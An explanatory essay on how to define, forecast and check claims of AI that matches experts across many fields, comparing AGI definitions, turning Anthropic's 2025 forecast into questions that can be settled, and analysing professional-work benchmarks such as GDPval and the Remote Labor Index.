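# Forecasting AI that matches experts across many fields, and how far to discount the claims

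## What "expert-level across many fields" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, about as well as people do it. The phrase "expert-level across many fields" has a similar meaning and is just as loose. Both are used in capability claims, which say that an AI system can, or by some date will be able to, do a certain kind of work to a certain standard. Developers make such claims when they release models, investors when they value companies, and forecasters when they predict future advances. Often the claim doesn't specify the standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model GPT-6 Astra marked the start of an "AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

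The phrase combines two quantities, level and breadth. "Expert-level" means as good as a practising professional in the field, but that is definite only once someone specifies which professionals (the median one, or one in the top tenth?) and how the comparison was made. Breadth is the share of fields or task types in which a system reaches that standard. A system can be very high on one and very low on the other. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

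### Ability, use and economic effect

If a developer announces that its system drafts contracts as well as a commercial lawyer, it may mean that lawyers in a test rated the system's drafts as highly as a colleague's, that law firms now send such drafts to clients, or that the system has made legal work cheaper. These are claims about ability, use and economic effect, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Graded work samples help assess ability, records from inside organisations use, and figures on prices, employment or productivity economic effect.

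An AI system can perform below its ability in practice for mundane reasons. In *Position*, the paper that proposed Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, "Expert" for the quality of its pictures but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that brought out its best work. In a more recent and more disputed case, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply.

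Broad ability also does not transform an economy on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that a technology must also improve over time, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. Economic claims also have their own measures, such as productivity. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI-driven automation would add no more than 0.66% to total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) over ten years. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite this figure against claims that AGI is here. The estimate predates the strongest current systems. Even if it proves right, it is poor evidence about ability, since a very able system that few firms adopt would add just as little.

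Heavy use does not show expert ability either, because a cheap system that works below professional standard can attract millions of users.

### Four definitions and what each requires

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into breadth, meaning the system must be good at many kinds of work, and autonomy, meaning it must do that work without a person directing every action. The charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform, or whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours spent on them or the wages earned. Physical labour is economically valuable, so on a plain reading it counts, though Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics research division in 2021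 as a hint that the company did not intend to include it.

The "Levels of AGI" scheme rates AI systems on performance and breadth. A system is "Emerging" if it equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human, "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so for writing English the comparison is with everyone literate and fluent in English, a much lower bar than professional writers. Breadth is either narrow or general, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way split and proposed five grades of breadth instead.

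Morris and colleagues give two quite different standards for how many tasks a general system must master. They define a rating as the minimum performance over "most" tasks. Later in the same paper, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and decline to specify it.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from human psychology instead of work. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10%. A system's scores are added together, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for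 long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. That is a fair complaint about a score of 57% or 90%, but it doesn't apply at 100%, which requires full marks in every ability. For anyone interested in jobs, a bigger limitation is that the score does not measure specialised economic know-how or directly predict automation, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

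Google DeepMind researchers have since moved in a similar direction. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose ten cognitive faculties and compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, a baseline that is also well below expert level. They report a profile across the faculties rather than one total, so a weakness in one faculty stays visible.

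The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, uses the strictest of the four definitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

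| Definition | Whom the system must match or beat | Breadth | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter (OpenAI) | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy |
| "Expert AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | 90th percentile of adults with the skill | Most non-physical tasks, share not fixed | Can learn new skills |
| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | All ten cognitive abilities | None |
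| Survey definition (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional | Every mainly non-physical occupation, 90% of tasks in each | On sale, at most five times the cost of human labour |

None of these definitions requires the economy to change. Morris and colleagues exclude deployment on principle, because legal and social hurdles would otherwise count as technical shortcomings. The survey definition comes closest to requiring use because it sets conditions on price and availability, but a product that nobody bought could still satisfy it.

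### A system strong in 70 fields out of 100

Evaluators test a hypothetical AI system on the same number of tasks in each of 100 fields of non-physical work. In 70 fields, it beats nine in ten working professionals on nearly every task, so its breadth at the 90th-percentile standard is 70%. In the other 30, it does better than an untrained person but worse than the median person with the relevant skill. Does this system count as AGI?

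A system that performs at expert level in 70 of 100 fields might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Seventy is most of the fields by count, but the system falls short if the other 30 account for 55% of the wages. Physical work matters too. If the 100 fields are all non-physical, make up 60% of the value of all paid work, and are equally valuable, the system covers 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the total, which is not most. The system must also be autonomous, so it fails if a person had to steer every step of the test, however good its output was.

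On the "Levels of AGI" scheme, the system's rating depends almost entirely on what share of tasks counts as "most", which Morris and colleagues left open. If it means more than half, the 70 strong fields qualify the system for Level 3, "Expert AGI", provided it can also learn new skills. If it means 90%, a figure they mention only as an example, the weak fields keep it at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", where they placed ChatGPT in 2023.

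The ten-ability score cannot be worked out from results by field. For example, the system may do badly in its 30 weak fields because it retains nothing from one week to the next, and those fields depend on long relationships with clients. If it got full marks on the other nine abilities, it would score 90%, which is high but still not AGI. It is just as possible for a system to score 100% and be weak in most of the 100 fields, because a well-educated adult doesn't necessarily have the expertise of a tax lawyer or a radiologist.

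Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the answer is clearly no. It would still be no if the system matched experts in 99 of 100 fields, or in all 100 but cost six times as much as the human experts.

An average can hide weak fields. If a system is at the 95th percentile of professionals in 70 fields and the 20th in the other 30, its mean percentile is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 20 = 72.5. A developer could truthfully say that it outperforms the typical professional "on average across 100 fields", but this would badly mislead a customer in one of the 30 weak fields.

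The survey definition has the best-specified parts, since someone could check its standard, task share and cost limit. But its threshold is the least useful for forecasting. Because it requires "every occupation", a system could take over an enormous amount of work and still not meet it. It seems better to keep the standard and forecast the share of fields in which AI reaches it, so that reaching it in 70 out of 100 fields counts as 70% rather than as a failure.

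### Benchmark, harness, time horizon and the ECI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI systems. The best ones keep their tasks private, because a model trained on the answers will score well whether or not it has the skill being tested. Hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from real jobs, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) still calls the reliance on benchmarks to predict job automation fundamentally flawed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that success on any collection of benchmarks amounts to general intelligence, which they take to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. Whatever definition a forecaster uses, the concern that performance drops when conditions change slightly applies to every test score.

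A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test or in use. It can change a result drastically, so a score reflects the model and the harness together. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard stresses that the model was the same in both runs. Burnell and colleagues say that crediting a model with gains from its harness is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, since that is what people will use.

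The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised it and explains it in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, the model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve of the model's success rate against human time. With duration on a logarithmic scale the curve has the form

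P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 10 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is only 2.5 hours. The horizon does not measure how long a model can run unattended, and a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any two-hour job. METR's tasks in this series come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times resemble those of a new hire more than those of someone who knows the project. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's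 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. A model earns a higher score by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, so the calculation estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty at the same time. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, and follow progress after models reach the top of older benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch set the scale, whose units are arbitrary, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) a score of 150. No score on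 the scale marks expert level, and a ten-point rise does not show which fields improved.

### The order of work

A forecast of expert-level AI starts by specifying which fields, which professionals, what share of tasks, and what date it covers. The imaginary system moved between Level 1 and Level 3 without any change in its abilities, so it is unwise to look at scores before fixing the wording. The next step is to check the evidence that the ability exists and is as broad as its promoters claim, including which harness produced the results and who graded them. A forecaster can project the ability forward only after these steps, using measured trends and other people's forecasts. Those forecasts depend on the definitions they used. For example, the median expert's date of 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is for "every occupation", not for 70 fields in 100.

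The result is a forecast of ability. To turn it into a forecast of use, a forecaster applies discounts, each of which reduces a forecast share or delays a forecast date to account for a specific obstacle. The obstacles are unreliable results, high cost, the messiness of real work, and the slow pace at which organisations adopt new tools. The forecaster then combines the discounts without counting the same obstacle twice. For example, a forecast based on the survey definition already includes a cost limit, so applying the full discount for cost as well would make it too pessimistic.

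## Turning a claim into questions that can be settled

A forecast can be settled if people who disagree about it today would agree, once its date has passed, on whether it came true. Many public claims about AI fail this test. Some months before GPT-6 Astra came out, Brockman described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. No later event could show that 75% was right and 50% wrong, because the figure is neither a probability nor a share of a list of tasks. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had already been achieved, his working definition was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. People could check whether that has happened, but hardly anyone else defines AGI that way.

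### The checklist

To rewrite a claim, a forecaster fixes eight things that the original usually leaves open.

| Fix | Write down | What goes wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which model and harness, and whether one system must do everything | Promoters add up the successes of several systems and credit one |
| Tasks | A list, or a rule for drawing tasks at random before the test | Promoters choose the tasks after seeing the results |
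| Comparison group | Which people, with how much time and which tools | "Expert" slides between a new graduate and a laureate |
| Success rate | The share of attempts that must succeed | One success in a hundred tries passes for an ability |
| Budget | The most that a task may cost in money and preparation | A result that costs far more than the expert counts as a match |
| Human help | Who may choose the problem, answer questions or correct errors | The system gets credit for people's work |
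| Date | A calendar day, and whether it applies to a demonstration or a release | "Early 2027" stretches into summer |
| Judge | A named source or named people, and a rule for disputes | Each side declares victory |

OpenAI was unusually open about some of these in August 2026, when it announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. It also explained that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But OpenAI did not give a success rate. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. Ten solutions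 from twelve attempts would suggest a very different ability from ten out of five hundred. The extent of human help is also hard to assess, because people chose the problems. After the announcement, users got two older models to prove one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window, so knowing which question to ask may have been a large part of solving the problem.

People can easily credit a result to the wrong AI system. Within days of the September claims that Astra was AGI, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra only helped formalise and verify it.

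### Anthropic's forecast of March 2025

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, advised the US Office of Science and Technology Policy on a national AI plan. It wrote in its submission that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic was firmer and expected that they "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

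These are different forecasts. "Could emerge as soon as" gives an earliest date, so the absence of powerful AI at the end of 2027 would not refute it. The announcement sets a deadline of "early 2027", which can reasonably be read as 31 March. Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic wrote without hedging that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. It seems fairest to grade the announcement, because its deadline comes first, and to keep January 2029 as a separate question.

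Anthropic listed four properties that powerful AI will have. The first compares it with Nobel Prize winners in disciplines "including biology, computer science, mathematics, and engineering". No Nobel Prize exists for the last three, so a usable question has to use each field's top prize instead. The questions below share the other terms: one model with a documented harness, no more than $100,000 of computing per task, people who may answer the model's questions but not correct its work, and a panel of five outsiders whom both sides accept in advance. Another forecaster could defend different numbers. Nobody has run these tests, so the verdicts apply to Anthropic's own wording.

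| Property | A question that would settle it by 31 March 2027 | Verdict on the original wording, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines | In at least three of the four named disciplines, do graders who don't know the author rate the model's work on 20 new research problems as good as or better than a top prizewinner's at least half the time? | Unmet |
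| Uses all the interfaces open to a person doing digital work | On 100 office tasks drawn at random, covering text, audio, video and browsing, does the model complete at least as many as the median office worker? | Undecidable |
| Works alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed | Does the model finish at least half of 50 week-long projects from five professions to the client's satisfaction, when ten of the briefs omit something it must ask about? | Met in programming, undecidable elsewhere |
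| Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Does the model complete at least 80% of set tasks on one machine of each kind? | Met, on a loose reading |

The case for the first property rests mostly on mathematics, where progress was very fast in 2026. In January, the mathematician Daniel Litt put current models at about the level of a contest problem. By May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (Alberto, 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, and that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had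 finished a series of independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not yet recognised the proof.

Some of OpenAI's ten August results, such as those on arithmetic circuits, belong to theoretical computer science, so a generous judge could pass two of the four named disciplines, which is still short of "most". Physicists are still debating a new approach to quantum gravity that one of them developed with Astra. No comparable result is known in biology or engineering, and Inc. Russia notes that biology researchers must still run experiments that AI cannot shorten.

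The second property is hard to judge because Anthropic did not specify how well a system has to operate the interfaces. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a leader in computer use and browsing, and AGI Society cites an OpenAI-reported score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on a computer. A system with that score can clearly operate the interfaces, but without a required success rate, a judge can't tell whether it qualifies. The property also includes generating video. OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, which was very expensive and, R&D World reports, ran on a different line of technology from its main models. A judge who accepts several systems working together will therefore be more lenient here than one who insists on a single model.

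Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 466* that AI systems have completed week-long programming tasks. But programming usually has clear instructions and automatic checks, and METR's November update found models weaker at work that calls for judgment. There is less evidence on asking for clarification. Analysts at the research firm Forrester judge in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that models can clarify goals through back-and-forth, "if unreliably".

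The physical property is the least demanding of the four because it requires only that the system can control machines. Clark describes Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and people using the model needed 181 minutes for the whole set. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 was completing all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes. Anthropic was testing its own models on only one robot, but the results are enough to meet such a loosely worded requirement.

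The forecast in the announcement comes true only if the same systems have all four properties, so it had not fully come true by December 2026, with about four months left on the reading used here. Splitting a claim also helps prevent overconfidence about the whole. Suppose a forecaster gives the four properties chances of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 15%. They are probably not independent, because one general advance would help with several, but the joint chance cannot exceed 40%, the chance of the least likely property.

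Anthropic has since reworded its forecast. By August 2026, its website said that it expected systems "smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields" within "the next few years". "Many" is weaker than "most", though "smarter than" is stronger than "matching or exceeding", and the date is now vague. Companies are entitled to update their forecasts, but a forecaster should still grade the 2025 wording and treat the new wording as a new claim.

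### Benchmarks as judges

A benchmark threshold is the cheapest judge and leaves the least room for argument on the day. The forecasting site Metaculus relies mainly on thresholds for its question on "weakly general" AI. In an older wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

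- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a chatbot from a person;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

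The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its exam answers or report on its progress in the game. The site's question on "general" AI has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on benchmarks of academic knowledge and programming, and use a robot to assemble a model car from written instructions.

Thresholds like these become hard to apply over time, even though they look objective. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and a developer that trains on much of the internet can hardly certify that its data contain fewer than ten SAT papers. The answer can also depend on a detail that few people care about. In the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which copied the Metaculus question, one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" clause. People may also still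 have to judge whether a system qualifies. Metaculus also accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system qualifies, and leaves disputes to a vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

A system can pass a benchmark without settling the broader claim the benchmark is meant to test. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the harness that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. That result could reasonably resolve a forecast that "AI will learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as ordinary people" as yes, but not a forecast of AGI, and ARC Prize itself warns against treating the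 result as evidence of AGI.

Benchmarks can also contain broken tasks, as OpenAI found in 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used sets of programming problems. If the tests reject correct answers on a share b of the tasks, a perfect system scores at most 1 − b. With b = 10%, a forecasting question that requires a score of 95% can never resolve yes, and a system must solve 80 ÷ 90 ≈ 89% of the sound tasks to score 80%.

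Scoring can err in the system's favour too. A staff member at METR (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 build text versions of two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, and in March judged them mostly playable but somewhat broken. In July, a closer look at *Slay the Spire* revealed moderate problems that the first scoring had missed, most of which only careful examination or an experienced player would catch. The staff member's general impression is that AI work, more than human work, often looks good at first and worse on inspection. This is one person's experience, but it is a good reason to wait some weeks before giving a final verdict on any complex product. A question that uses a benchmark should also name the version and state whether a corrected set replaces the original.

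### Panels of people

Panels can judge things that no benchmark covers, such as whether a screenplay is any good. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed to let one settle a bet. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can perform eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

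1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately;
2. do the same for new novels;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
6. reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert;
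7. write Pulitzer-calibre books;
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
10. convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage count the last four tasks as matching the level of the most proficient humans. Even if AI completes all of the first six, Brundage needs two of those four to win.

Marcus and Brundage fixed most of the checklist. The budget is about $1 million of computing plus ten person-weeks per task. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges, whom both men must accept, may consult anyone and take months. They must also decide whether a task is feasible within that budget, even if nobody has attempted it, which gives them a lot of discretion. Daniel Litt discussed his concerns about the tenth task with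 Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. Marcus and Brundage then narrowed the task to 20 out of 20 papers whose proofs use only results that formal libraries already contain or nearly contain.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, a bettor in Brundage's position breaks even with a 20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91% chance of winning. But both men will donate their stakes whatever happens, and the winner only chooses the charity, so 91% is a poor estimate of how likely Brundage thinks he is to win.

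Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the day of Astra's launch, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the panel has not ruled. The tenth task looks the closest to being met, given how much mathematics models have since formalized in Lean, but nobody seems to have run the 20-paper test.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped develop one definition of AGI, the ten-ability score, and then turned to the harder tasks in his bet. The bet is older than the definition, which weakens the charge. He did switch between two standards, but he had published both before Astra existed. Forrester also published its criteria early, in August 2025, and declares on that basis that AGI has arrived. Publishing criteria in advance prevents them from being changed later, but they can still be too easy to meet.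 Forrester's lowest stage requires only a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is far from expert-level work across many fields.

The expert panel with the most money at stake never gave a known verdict. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept certain exclusive rights until AGI, and an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel could act only after such a declaration, and the companies had not published the contract's definition of AGI. In February 2026 they stated that the definition and process were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and set it to end in 2032. OpenAI's revenue-share payments now run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention the panel.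 Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, infers that the AGI clause is dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. That inference is very likely right.

### Outcomes in the market

Before the panel, the two companies had a test based on profits. Willison cites a December 2024 report in The Information that their 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but a very profitable chatbot might be far below expert level in most fields, and an expert-level system could earn little if competitors sold the same thing for less. The contract also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have to judge whether a system had that ability.

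*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), uses company revenues as criteria because the figures are public and verifiable. One criterion is whether Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Marcus put his chance of losing at about 4%, mostly because of oddities such as fraud at one of the companies. So even a clear market criterion can be met for reasons unrelated to the claim. Such criteria are best kept for claims about use or economic effect.

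A benchmark is usually enough to settle a claim about ability if the field is narrow and its tasks have checkable answers. Broader claims need a panel, ideally one that grades work without knowing who or what produced it. Where the right threshold is unclear, a forecaster can write two questions, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold. *Hurtling through 2026*, a set of capability forecasts, pairs low-end and high-end predictions in this way. One high-end prediction requires an original text adventure game, made from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as a named classic. If the low-end prediction comes true and the high-end one doesn't, the forecaster learns roughly where the ability stands.

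## Checking the evidence that the ability is broad

A forecaster needs results from enough fields to estimate the share in which a system meets the standard. Those results can vary widely between tests, even when the developers of each test present it as a measure of economically valuable work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that graders rated the model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model automated 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance work.

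### Four tests of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that produce more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote in a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation graded the results by comparing unlabelled pieces of work, spending an average of over an hour on each comparison. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, and the grading was not perfectly blind because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

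When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first with 47.6%. In February 2026, Epoch AI's comparison *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) put the top score at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* then reported 83.0%.

When graders can declare ties, parity is a win-plus-tie rate above 50%. If two people do equally good work and a share t of comparisons are ties, each has a win-plus-tie rate of t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, which puts parity at 57%, so it clearly passed. Claude Opus 4.1's rate was below 50%, so it was below parity however many ties it had.

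*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real commissions, such as floor plans, product animations and musical arrangements. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers who had already done the work. The average project cost $633. For each one, three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the majority decides. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

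Anthropic's Fable 5 set the current record in July 2026, but sources report two different figures for it. Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's results page now shows 15.8%, as does the center's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), published on 29 July. The most likely explanation is a small change in how many projects the evaluators counted. Thirty-eight successes out of 240 projects is 15.8%. No whole number of successes out of 240 gives 16.1%, but 38 out of 236 does, so the earlier figure may have left out four projects that were not yet graded.

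Whatever the reason for the gap, it amounts to less than one project and is far smaller than the sampling error. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.158 × 0.842 ÷ 240) ≈ 4.6 percentage points either way. The 15.8% seems to be the latest published record, and it predates GPT-6 Astra, so today's best systems would probably score higher. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark paper from October, still cites an old score of 2.5% as the best result.

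*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote its 480 tasks, which an agent carries out in a simulated office with files and applications. An AI judge checks each answer against a rubric, a list of facts or features the answer must contain. Gemini 3 Flash led at launch in January 2026 with 24.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30% by February.

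*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test and the most useful one for breadth. It grouped US occupations into 55 fields of digital work and collected tasks in every field. More than 250 experts contributed, and many supplied past projects that had taken days or weeks. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks and none of the 38 hardest.

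| Test | Tasks | Human time per task | Grading | Public tasks | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, written by experts in 44 occupations | About 7 hours on average | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | 220 | 47.6% (September 2025), 74% (February 2026), 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 | Three people compare the AI's work with a freelancer's | 10 | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
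| APEX-Agents | 480, written by experts in three professions | About 2 hours on average | AI judge with a rubric | 480 | 24.0% (January 2026), 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490, from experts in 55 fields | Hours to weeks | Mostly automatic checks | 150 | 24.0% (June 2026) |

### Why the scores differ so much

Brand and Burnham compared the first three tests when their top scores were 74%, 4% and 30%. They expected progress on all three to track real usefulness, but in helping with isolated tasks rather than replacing whole jobs.

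Self-contained instructions help explain why GDPval scores are so high. The prompt and its files supply the context for the task, whereas in APEX-Agents the agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates and unrelated projects. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. But the briefs in the Remote Labor Index are also self-contained, so missing context can't explain its low scores.

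The type of output is a better explanation. GDPval tasks mostly call for research and writing, and about 90% of APEX-Agents tasks end in a text answer, while the Remote Labor Index includes many projects involving video, design and 3D models. In its 2025 tests, evaluators marked 46% of the AI deliverables as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as containing corrupted files, with some deliverables in several categories. Agents still matched freelancers on some projects in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualisation. In the July 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed.

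Task length only partly explains the differences in scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three but the middle score. Within GDPval, win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. For example, transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but hard for current models, while some digital art takes a person hours and a model minutes.

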